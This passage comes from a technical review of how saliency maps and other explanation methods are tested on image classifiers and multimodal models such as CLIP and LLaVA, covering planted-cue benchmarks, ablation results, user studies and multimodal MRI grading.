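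Average results from other images are not enough to judge a single map. To test the earlier claim about a highlighted patch on a chest X-ray, the tester can replace that patch with healthy-looking tissue, do the same separately for each of 99 other patches of the same size and shape elsewhere in the lungs, and compare the drops in the "pneumonia" logit. If the highlighted patch were no different from the others, replacing it would cause the largest drop only about 1 time in 100.

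## Testing on cases where the right answer is known

In a known-answer test, the tester builds a case in which the important evidence is known in advance. For example, the tester adds a hospital tag to every X-ray with a certain diagnosis, trains a network that relies on the tag, and checks whether the saliency map highlights it. In an ablation test, the tester instead has to infer what the network relies on from its response to damaged images, and that response can be misleading.

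### Checking that the network uses the planted evidence

A network may not learn a planted cue, because the images usually contain other evidence for the same label. The tester therefore has to measure the network's reliance on the cue without consulting a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, j. They then added the cue and recorded how often the prediction switched to j:

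spurious score = Pr( prediction with the cue = j | prediction without the cue ≠ j )

If a network classifies 200 hand X-rays as those of older children, and adding the tag changes 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used a different check in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network on pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then tested it on backgrounds without any animal. It classified 97% of them correctly.

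The 97% result shows that the background is enough for the network to give its answer, but not that the network ignores the animal. The spurious score is stricter because the cue has to override everything else in the image, but a network with a perfect score might still use the bones as well as the tag when both point to the same class. Both studies compared maps with a mask that assigns all the importance to the cue, so a map that also highlights the bones scores worse even if the network does use them. To justify such a mask, the tester should also replace the bones while leaving the tag in place and confirm that the output stays the same.

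### Top-ranked pixels against bottom-ranked pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They started with ordinary datasets, for which nobody knows the right answer, and adapted ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test from the previous section. Their version, DiffROAR, keeps only k% of the pixels in each image, sets the rest to zero, and trains new networks on the results:

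DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% kept − accuracy with only the bottom k% kept

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and averaged five runs for each value of k. ImageNet-10 in the table is a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes.

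| Network and images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, house numbers (SVHN) | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fully connected, clothing (Fashion MNIST) | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below about 40% | Largely positive |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below about 40% | Largely positive |

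Three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points at k = 20% after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. Training against larger alterations raised the score further on all four datasets.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests retrained networks instead of the original one, and the shape of the removed area can affect its scores. Shah and colleagues add that DiffROAR gives no information if every pixel reveals the label equally well, because no ranking of the pixels can then be better than another. Dropping the retraining step did not help, because the results varied between architectures and even the ordinary fully connected networks passed.

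### Gradients on an empty block

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square crossed by lines and is the same for both classes. The trained networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. An accurate saliency map should therefore highlight only the digit.

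The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

The researchers' explanation is feature leakage, in which the map of one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. In half the BlockMNIST images the digit is at the bottom rather than the top, so the network has to respond to strokes in both places. To test this explanation, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. These networks reached only about 55% accuracy when the digit was moved to the bottom, which confirms that they had learned to respond to digits only at the top. The researchers also checked whether the gradients were left over from the random initial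 weights, but gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose that an input has ten numbers, one of the first five is +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The label is the sign of the non-zero number. The simplest rule that works is

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), only the first number carries evidence. But the gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the rest, whichever position holds the evidence.

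A linear rule has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient highlights the same positions for every input. A network with a hidden layer can have a different gradient for each input, but Shah and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to. They studied infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer on a generalised version of this data with a little noise. If training converges, it reaches a solution that separates the classes by the largest margin. At least one such solution has gradients of equal size at all the positions where evidence can appear and of zero elsewhere. The theorem doesn't rule out other solutions with the same margin, but the gradients of ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units followed the pattern it describes. After adversarial training, the same networks highlighted only the right position.

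The sum also suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who may change every number by up to 0.35 can lower the first from 1 to 0.65 and the other four from 0 to −0.35. The sum falls to 0.65 − 1.4 = −0.75, and the answer is wrong. Now replace each xᵢ in the sum by

h(xᵢ) = ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)

which ignores any value between −0.5 and 0.5. After the same attack, the first number still contributes 0.15 and the others contribute nothing, so the answer stays correct. The gradient for the original input is now 1 at the first position and 0 at the rest. This example only illustrates the idea, and Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in realistic networks.

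Even when leakage occurs, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because drawing a stroke of a digit in the null block could change the logit. Shah and colleagues concede that this seems natural in hindsight, but note that a user could easily conclude that the network had relied on the square. In the example with ten numbers, gradient × input avoids the error because it assigns 1 to the first position and 0 to every zero input. It would not reliably avoid the error in BlockMNIST, because the multiplication would leave the white lines in the null block visible.

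Adversarial training cannot give a better saliency map of an existing network because it produces a different network. The new network is usually less accurate on ordinary images, as it was in the experiments by Bhusal and colleagues.

### Evidence in more than one place

BlockMNIST has one relevant object per image. A real network's decision may depend on a combination of objects, as when it recognises a baseball bat from a player and a glove. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark called SMERF to test whether saliency maps can show such combinations. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three objects in random places. It may contain an A, a B or no letter, and it may or may not contain a large box and a small box, which gives 12 types of image.

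The researchers trained networks on seven labelling rules. Two were simple, such as "1 if the large box is present". The other five involved several objects, such as "1 if both boxes are present". To check that each network had learned its rule, they measured its accuracy separately on each type of image. Comparing types that differ in a single object shows whether that object affects the answer. Accuracy was at least 90% for every type, and usually close to 100%.

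A map counted as successful if more than half of its total attribution fell on the relevant objects. On the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did not. Only one form of DeepLIFT succeeded on every type of image for both simple rules. Even when the rule stayed the same, adding an irrelevant object to the image drew attribution away from the relevant one.

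All methods did worse on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached the threshold on average, and only one form of LRP succeeded on every type of image, and only on the rule about both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule a network followed. Adversarial training improved the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but every method still did worse on the complex ones. When the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst results of every method were far below the threshold, even for simple rules.

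Some of these failures depend on what the map is supposed to show. Under one rule, when the large box is present, the label is 1 only if the small box is too. When the large box is absent, the letter determines the label, and A means 0 and B means 1. An image with a B, the large box and no small box therefore has the label 0. Kim and colleagues expect the map for such an image to highlight only the box, because changing the letter would not change the label. Thirteen of 15 methods had their worst result on this type of image, and most put more attribution on the letter than on the box.

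Yet an exact division of the score would also give the letter something. The network's score for label 1 is 1 for the letter alone, 0 for the box alone and 0 for both. The rule assigns no label to a blank image, so suppose that the network gives it 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the objects could be added:

letter: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (0 − 0)] = 0.25

box: ½ × [(0 − 0.5) + (0 − 1)] = −0.75

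The letter receives a quarter of the total attribution, ignoring signs. If the blank image scored 0, the letter and the box would receive equal shares, and an exact map would miss the threshold. But the letter's share under Shapley values is never the larger one as long as the blank image's score lies between the scores for the two labels. Disagreement over the right answer can therefore explain some highlighting of the letter, but probably not the amount that most methods produced.

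### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

Developers often use saliency maps to find faults, and two studies by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how well this works. In the 2020 study, the maps from 15 explainers responded to the planted sky and bamboo. Thirteen of them had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 when compared with a mask that covered the whole background but not the animal. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, had done best in ROAR but scored only 0.06 and 0.08 here.

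All 15 explainers scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a second, more lenient mask. VarGrad, which scored 0.08 on the first mask, scored 0.98 on the second. Adebayo and colleagues made the second mask by weighting the first with the explainer's own map of the empty background, so a high score mainly shows that adding an animal did not change the map of the background much.

Maps were less useful for detecting other faults. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same training image from networks that had learned it with the right label and with the wrong one. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would be unlikely to recognise a mislabelled image from its map. They also gave a picture of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits and mapped the result. The plain gradient map had an SSIM of 0.70 with the map from a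 network trained on clothing, although the rank correlation was about 0.001. Someone looking at the map might not notice that the network had been trained on the wrong kind of image.

In the sky and bamboo experiment, the researchers knew where to look. The 2022 study asked what happens when the user does not. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds, and planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. They then compared maps from faulty and normal networks. These are the SSIM values for the tag in hand X-rays:

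| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps, X-rays with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps, X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

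All four methods highlight the tag in both rows, even though the network in the second row ignores it. For the plain gradient, the two rows differ by only 0.09. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag's location slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). The tag's sharp edges may be enough to make it stand out. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and a known-answer test needs a normal network as a control.

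The last row represents a user who does not know about the tag and looks at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the similarity is high, this user could not detect the fault from the map. That applies to Guided Backpropagation, but values between 0.2 and 0.4 are weak similarity on their own scale. The lower values don't show that the user would notice the fault, since the user has no normal network for comparison, and two separately trained networks may have different maps anyway. A more direct argument is that a map can't highlight a tag that is not in the image.

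None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. A map shows which parts of an image matter, but not which of their properties, so when the background is highlighted, the model could be responding to its colour, its objects or its blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure that can compare all types of explainer on this task. However, a measure may pick up differences between faulty and normal networks that a person looking at a few maps would miss, so such results cannot replace a user study.

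### Planted cues and natural ones

Results with planted cues may not carry over to natural ones. A planted tag has sharp edges, stays in one place and predicts its class almost perfectly, whereas natural shortcuts are often spread out or only partly reliable. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave slight traces across the whole image. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that such evaluations might not transfer to real-world settings, and calls for a shared collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models.

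This objection weakens good results more than bad ones. An explainer that finds a bright tag may still miss a scanner's traces, but one that misses the tag is unlikely to do better on something fainter. Kim and colleagues therefore treat performance on SMERF as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings, and the drop with stadium backgrounds supports them. Some bad results may not carry over to other settings, though. BlockMNIST places the digit at the top or bottom equally often, which encourages leakage, so gradients may do better when the evidence is always in the same place. The experiments also used convolutional or fully connected networks, and their numbers may not apply to transformers.

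Testers can reduce the gap by planting a cue that resembles the one they fear the network relies on. Suppose a hospital worries that its pneumonia network uses the markings of a portable scanner. It could train one copy of the network with similar markings added to the X-rays of pneumonia patients, and another with the markings spread equally over patients with and without pneumonia. If the spurious score confirms that only the first copy relies on the markings, the hospital can show maps from both copies to someone who does not know which is which. The explainer is useful for detecting this fault only if that person can tell the copies apart.

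### Agreement with an expert's outline

Many medical studies compare saliency maps with outlines that doctors have drawn around a disease. This comparison measures plausibility, but it is not a known-answer test because the outlines don't show what the network used.

The most detailed comparison of this kind on chest X-rays used CheXpert, a large public dataset. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten types of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a tube, and three others drew their own outlines as a human benchmark. Researchers computed maps with seven explainers, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP. They measured the overlap between outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) and the hit rate (how often the map's highest point fell inside the reference outline).

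Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, it was still 24.0% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, but Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings. It had the most trouble with small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident.

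These results are a good reason to avoid using Grad-CAM to find the borders of a lesion. They do not prove that its maps are unfaithful, and the researchers acknowledge that either the network or the explainer could be at fault. Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the network would rank the one with the device higher about 97% of the time, yet the overlap was only 0.163. A network can recognise a tube from a short piece of it, so a faithful map need not cover the rest. That can't explain why the map's highest point missed the device in almost two thirds of cases. Blurring from the coarse grid could explain it, or the network may have relied on something near the device.

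A good match does not prove faithfulness either. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed Grad-CAM maps of 100 chest X-rays and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review left out incorrect ones, where a user most needs a warning. The clinicians also noticed attention to artefacts in 9% of the maps. This finding may be more useful to a developer than the high average because it suggests specific faults to check.

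### Whether maps help people

Even a faithful map has little practical value if people cannot use it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition programs. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network, 2 for one that relied on the background and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. But participants mostly said they rejected a network because its predictions were wrong, not because of its maps. They looked at the maps more closely only for the network that relied on the background, and some still recommended it. People who know less about the subject than these participants knew about dogs might depend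 more on the maps.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible misleading cues and included a control condition with predictions but no explanations. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The median recommendations were:

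| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the faulty network with any method, so the researchers conclude that none was effective. This is correct if the goal is rejection, but SmoothGrad did lower the median for the faulty network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, and left the normal network at 4. A developer who became unsure might investigate further. With a warning, only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty network, probably because it let them ask about a suspected cue directly. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the control group that received a warning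 preferred the faulty network.

Trials on other tasks have also been discouraging. Shah and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Chu and colleagues in which explanations did not make people more accurate at a classification task. Adebayo and colleagues cite one by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of a network but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

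Studies without a proper control can make saliency maps look much more helpful. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without maps and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But the reading with maps always came second, so practice and familiarity with the images could explain part of the improvement. A fairer trial would randomise the order and include a second reading without maps. It would also need a condition that shows only the network's prediction, to separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the prediction.

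A broader objection from AI safety research is that researchers too often call an explainer successful because its maps look right or score well on an abstract measure, when they should ask whether it helps engineers find or fix faults. A map describes how a network handles one input, and an engineer might learn as much by running the network on many test images and looking for patterns in its mistakes. On this view, maps should have to beat that simpler method. A large study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, supports the objection. It found that saliency maps helped people no more than similar images from the training set did.

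The same line of research tested 16 explainers on networks with a hidden fault, in which a small trigger pattern changes the network's answer. Most maps came closer to the trigger's true location than an edge detector did, but all except one did worse than a blank map. This is due in large part to the measure used, the average difference between the map and a mask of the trigger. Suppose a trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels. A blank map is wrong by 1 at each of those pixels, so its average difference is 0.01. A map that gives the trigger pixels 1 and every other pixel 0.02 shows the trigger clearly, but its average difference is 0.0198, almost twice as large.

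The explainers have had at least one practical success. In a 2022 project, word-level attributions helped people make small edits to texts that caused a language classifier to fail. The work took a lot of human effort and found only failures close to the original examples.

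## How a map for a multimodal model can contradict the map for one input

A multimodal model takes several kinds of input, called modalities, such as a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. Most explainers for image classifiers also run on such a model, but the saliency map for the image may change, or even reverse, when only the text changes. The change may mean that the explainer has failed, or it may correctly reflect how the model combines its inputs.

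### How models combine image and text

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, has two separate encoders. One turns the image into a list of numbers v, and the other turns the caption into a list t of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar for pairs that belong together. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, explain the matching score, which is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

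S = v·t / (|v| × |t|)

After scaling both lists to length 1, the score is the sum of the products v_c × t_c, and its gradient at pixel i is

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ_c t_c × ∂v_c/∂xᵢ

The image encoder never receives the caption, so v and its slopes are the same for every caption. The caption supplies the weights, t, that combine those slopes into the gradient of the matching score. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) and that brightening a pixel changes its two components at rates of 0.8 and −0.6. The pixel's gradient is 0.8 for a caption with t = (1, 0) and −0.6 for one with t = (0, 1), so brightening the pixel raises the first caption's score and lowers the second's. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) maps the matching scores of five models with absolute gradients, which would hide this change of sign.

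LLaVA answers questions about images by combining the image and the question inside a language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. CLIP's image encoder processes the image as 576 patches, and a small adapter network converts each result into a visual token, a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words. The visual tokens come before the question. Each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the question cannot change how the model processes the visual tokens, but it does change what later tokens take from them. The gradient of the answer's logit passes back through those later tokens, so it depends on the question too, though in a less simple way than in CLIP.

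Some newer models receive the same image more than once. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) examined one such model, InternVL-3.5, in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. It receives a small copy of the whole image plus several detailed tiles, so an object appears in two sets of tokens, and a map has to cover both.

### Two contradictions between correct maps

Two very small models show how correct maps can disagree. Let v and t now be single numbers that stand for the evidence from the image and from the text. The first model multiplies them:

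S = v × t

The image gradient is t, so changing t from 1 to −1 while v stays at 1 changes the gradient from 1 to −1. For example, v might measure how clearly a dog is visible, with t = 1 for the question "Is there a dog?" and t = −1 for "Is the dog missing?". The pixels that support a yes to the first question count against a yes to the second.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also reverses sign, giving the image and the text ½ each when t = 1 and −½ each when t = −1. The score is zero if either input is zero, so the equal split does not mean that each input supplied half of the score independently. An effect that appears only when both inputs are present is called synergy.

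The second model outputs the larger of the two numbers:

S = max(v, t)

With v = 0.8 and t = 0.9, the output is 0.9 and the image gradient is 0, because a slight change to the image has no effect. If we blank the text by setting t to 0, the output is 0.8 and the image gradient is 1. Integrated Gradients similarly assigns the image 0 when the text is present and 0.8 when it is blank. The inputs are redundant because either alone is enough for nearly the same answer.

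In both models, each map is correct for the function it explains. Fixing t at 0.9 and fixing it at 0 give different functions of the image. The first map describes what the image adds to this text, and the second describes the image's effect without the text, so a contradiction between them does not prove that either is wrong. A contradiction with a map from a separate classifier trained only on images is even weaker evidence of error, because that map explains a network with different weights.

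Saliency maps for CLIP can change with the text for good reasons. In one photograph from Zhao and colleagues, the map for "holding" highlighted a person's hands, while the map for "standing" highlighted the legs and some sticks in the snow. In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues discuss an apple that CLIP labelled "Granny Smith" with 85.6% probability. With a piece of paper reading "iPod" in the picture, that probability fell to 0.1% and "iPod" rose to 99.7%. Their maps for the two labels still separated the apple from the paper. The apple can still match its own label when the other label matches better.

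### CLIP maps that favour the background

Other surprising maps of CLIP are probably errors. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared each patch's final features with the text and found that the background often matched an object's name better than the object did. They called this "opposite visualization". The average map value on the object minus the average on the background was negative for all 20 combinations of five image encoders and four datasets, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%.

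Grad-CAM did little better. Its contrast on the VOC 2012 photographs was −14.5% with a transformer as the image encoder and 1.8% with a ResNet-50.

*Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had already reported the preference for background and attributed it to the pooling step, which merges the patch features into one list. One of its remedies was to reverse the map. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this changed the contrast for ResNet-50 on VOC 2012 from −27.88% to 27.88%. Reversing a map adds no information about the network, so such a gain shows only that the map agrees better with the outline of the object.

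Li and colleagues instead blame self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information. They found that the best-matching patch mostly collects information from unrelated regions. Their method, CLIP Surgery, changes the calculation so that each patch draws on patches with similar content. This change in the last layer alone raised the contrast on another dataset from −16.7% to 29.1%, and the full method reached 34.3%. The full method also subtracts features shared by all classes to remove scattered bright spots, many of which appeared even when the text was an empty string and so had little to do with the named object.

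The original similarity maps are weak evidence about CLIP's decisions. Zhao and colleagues point out that the transformer version computes its score from a single summary token and never uses the final features of the patches. The gradient of the score with respect to those features is therefore zero, and a similarity map can favour the background even if the score depends on the object. CLIP Surgery's maps come from a modified calculation, so they also may not show which parts of the image the original model's score depends on.

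In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting 33,000 images was on average 23.8 percentage points lower than on the originals, with some classes losing more than 50 points and others almost none. The editing may also have altered the objects, so the background may not account for the whole drop. They also used their own explainer to sort CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and attributed only 9.1% of them to the background. A map that highlights the background can therefore be correct for some images, but the similarity maps' consistent preference for backgrounds is probably an artefact.

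### Noisy maps and newer explainers

Chen and colleagues found that common explainers often gave noisy maps for convolutional versions of CLIP. When they drew boxes around the highlighted regions, Grad-CAM scored 38.9% on a set of photographs with one main object, lower than the 52.5% scored by a fixed blob in the centre of every image.

gScoreCAM uses only the 300 of CLIP's 3,072 feature maps with the largest gradients. Its developers suspected that each map responds to many unrelated things, including written words, so that adding up all of them produces clutter. The method masks the image with each selected map in turn and uses the resulting matching scores as weights. This raised the box score to 56.6%, and from 11.6% to 20.8% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded.

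Their own controls weaken this explanation. The scores were 55.1% and 18.6% with 300 randomly chosen feature maps, and 57.8% and 20.4% with all 3,072, so most of the gain must come from the weights and not from leaving out feature maps. About 47% of Grad-CAM's weights were negative, and its average map before the final ReLU was negative everywhere, which may explain why so little of the object remained.

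Box scores measure only plausibility. Zhao and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their explainer, Grad-ECLIP, scores patch i as

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ_c w_c × λᵢ × u_ic )

Here u_ic is the value that patch i passes to the summary token in channel c of the last attention layer, w_c is the gradient of the matching score with respect to that channel, and λᵢ measures how closely the patch's key matches the summary token's query. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi later added their own explainer, CCI, which groups similar patches, blocks attention to one group at a time and records the drop in the matching score.

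| Explainer | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Highest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | – |

CCI builds its map from ablations, so its lead on an ablation test is unsurprising. Neither study reports results for a random ranking. Both stop the tests after altering half the pixels, so at least half of the image is visible throughout the deletion test and at most half throughout the insertion test. A random ranking should therefore have a larger deletion area than insertion area, and Grad-CAM's result is not necessarily worse than chance.

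Transformers split attention into several parallel parts, called heads, but Grad-ECLIP runs CLIP with a single head when it makes its maps. Maps made with the original heads highlighted more of the object's surroundings, so the single-head maps may leave out context that the original model uses.

In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP maps. The questions with maps always came second, so practice could explain part of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

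Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven explainers on nearly 2,000 artworks. Under a lenient standard for overlap, CLIP Surgery located 52.3% of the annotated objects in one dataset and 28.8% in the other, while Grad-CAM located 26.8% and 13.9%. In a survey, 33 participants marked the relevant regions themselves and then ranked the maps by how well they matched. CLIP Surgery was again among the best, and Grad-CAM and its two closest relatives came last. Both tests measure plausibility, meaning how well the maps agree with human judgment. Schneider also notes that no explainer can recover a concept the model does not represent, which may be why the maps for "thief" in a crucifixion scene were inconsistent.

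The text encoder can also cause errors. Bilgiç et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, attribute some misplaced highlights to overlap in meaning between words, which causes the map for one word to highlight regions that belong to a related word.

### Removing the object or the top-ranked tokens

For LLaVA, Neo and colleagues tested whether Integrated Gradients finds the visual tokens that the model needs. They chose photographs with one small target object and kept only those where covering the object with noise made the model stop recognising it. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token and checked whether correct answers became wrong. The model had to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of correct answers that LLaVA-1.5 lost:

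| Tokens removed | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6 on average) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4 on average) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Top 20 by Integrated Gradients | 33.3 | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| Top 40 by Integrated Gradients | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| 40 random tokens | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Removing the object and its surroundings hurt performance more than removing a slightly larger number of tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients, though the attributions were still far better than chance. The researchers computed the attributions for the answer "Yes" to the yes-or-no question, so only the yes-or-no column tests the map on the question it explains.

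The sample for the first two columns also seems small. All their percentages are multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for the random tokens, which suggests about 40 of the dataset's 4,318 photographs were used. The difference in the yes-or-no test would then be between 20 lost answers and 14. The evidence from a second model, LLaVA-Phi, is stronger because its yes-or-no percentages fit a sample of 488. It lost 86.5% of its correct answers without the object and its surroundings, compared with 26.6% without the top 40 tokens.

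Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 2,248 objects. They digitally erased each object and kept only cases where the models then failed to detect it. Unlike Neo and colleagues, they computed separate attributions for naming the object and for drawing a box around it. These are the success rates, in per cent, after removing about 8% of the visual tokens:

| Tokens removed | Naming, LLaVA-7B | Naming, LLaVA-13B | Box, LLaVA-7B | Box, LLaVA-13B |
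|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| Object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Top-ranked by Integrated Gradients | 44.0 | 49.2 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| Random | 56.6 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 45.3 |

Integrated Gradients came much closer to the object tokens on boxes than on names, probably because the object tokens carry redundant information about the name. Shuffling all the visual tokens did not reduce LLaVA's success at naming objects, so single tokens seem to identify the object wherever they are. If the top-ranked tokens are scattered, the remaining object tokens can still supply the name. The researchers also ranked tokens by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, so they may have removed some that counted against the answer.

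InternVL-3.5 shows the same kind of redundancy between its two views of an image, a set of detailed tiles and a small copy. Its success at naming objects fell by 6.6 points when the object was removed from the tiles, by 9.5 when it was removed from the small copy, and by 50.1 when it was removed from both. Each view can largely replace the other, so this is redundancy in the sense used here, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues call it synergy. As in the maximum example, a low attribution for one view would not mean that the view lacks the evidence.

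In the experiment by Neo and colleagues, Integrated Gradients did far better than random selection. The experiment included no image-only model, so it cannot show that combining modalities caused the shortfall. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025; not the Agarwal who wrote the background study) therefore goes too far in citing the experiment as evidence that gradient-based explanations are ineffective for multimodal models.

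### One map for four brain scans

The inputs to a multimodal model can all be images. In *One Map Does Not Fit All*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2021) tested 16 explanation methods on networks that grade brain tumours as low or high from four types of MRI scan: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. The five networks, trained on different splits of data from 369 patients, had an average accuracy of 87.8%.

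The researchers measured the importance of each scan type without using maps, by setting scans to zero in every combination and computing Shapley values from the changes in accuracy. In the first network, T1C had an importance of 0.55, FLAIR 0.16, T1 0.03 and T2 −0.04. They then added up the positive attributions on each scan and checked whether the totals ranked the scan types in the same order.

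Most explanation methods generally identified the important scan types, but the results varied greatly between patients. Grad-CAM could not identify them because it gives the same map for all four scans. These networks merge the scans in their first layer, so the later feature maps that Grad-CAM uses are not specific to any one scan.

The measured importance depends on how the network responds to blank scans, because Shapley values sum to the accuracy with all scans minus the accuracy when all are blank. In four networks this sum was between 0.63 and 0.70, which implies an accuracy of about 20% on blank scans. That is roughly the share of low-grade tumours, so these networks probably graded every blank scan as low. In the remaining network the values summed to 0.03, so its accuracy on blank scans must have been about 80%, as if it graded them all as high. Grading blank scans as high instead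 of low would be enough to produce such small values, though Jin and colleagues suggest poor training as the reason.

They also combined importance with location:

MSFI = Σₘ φₘ × (share of map m inside the tumour) / Σₘ φₘ

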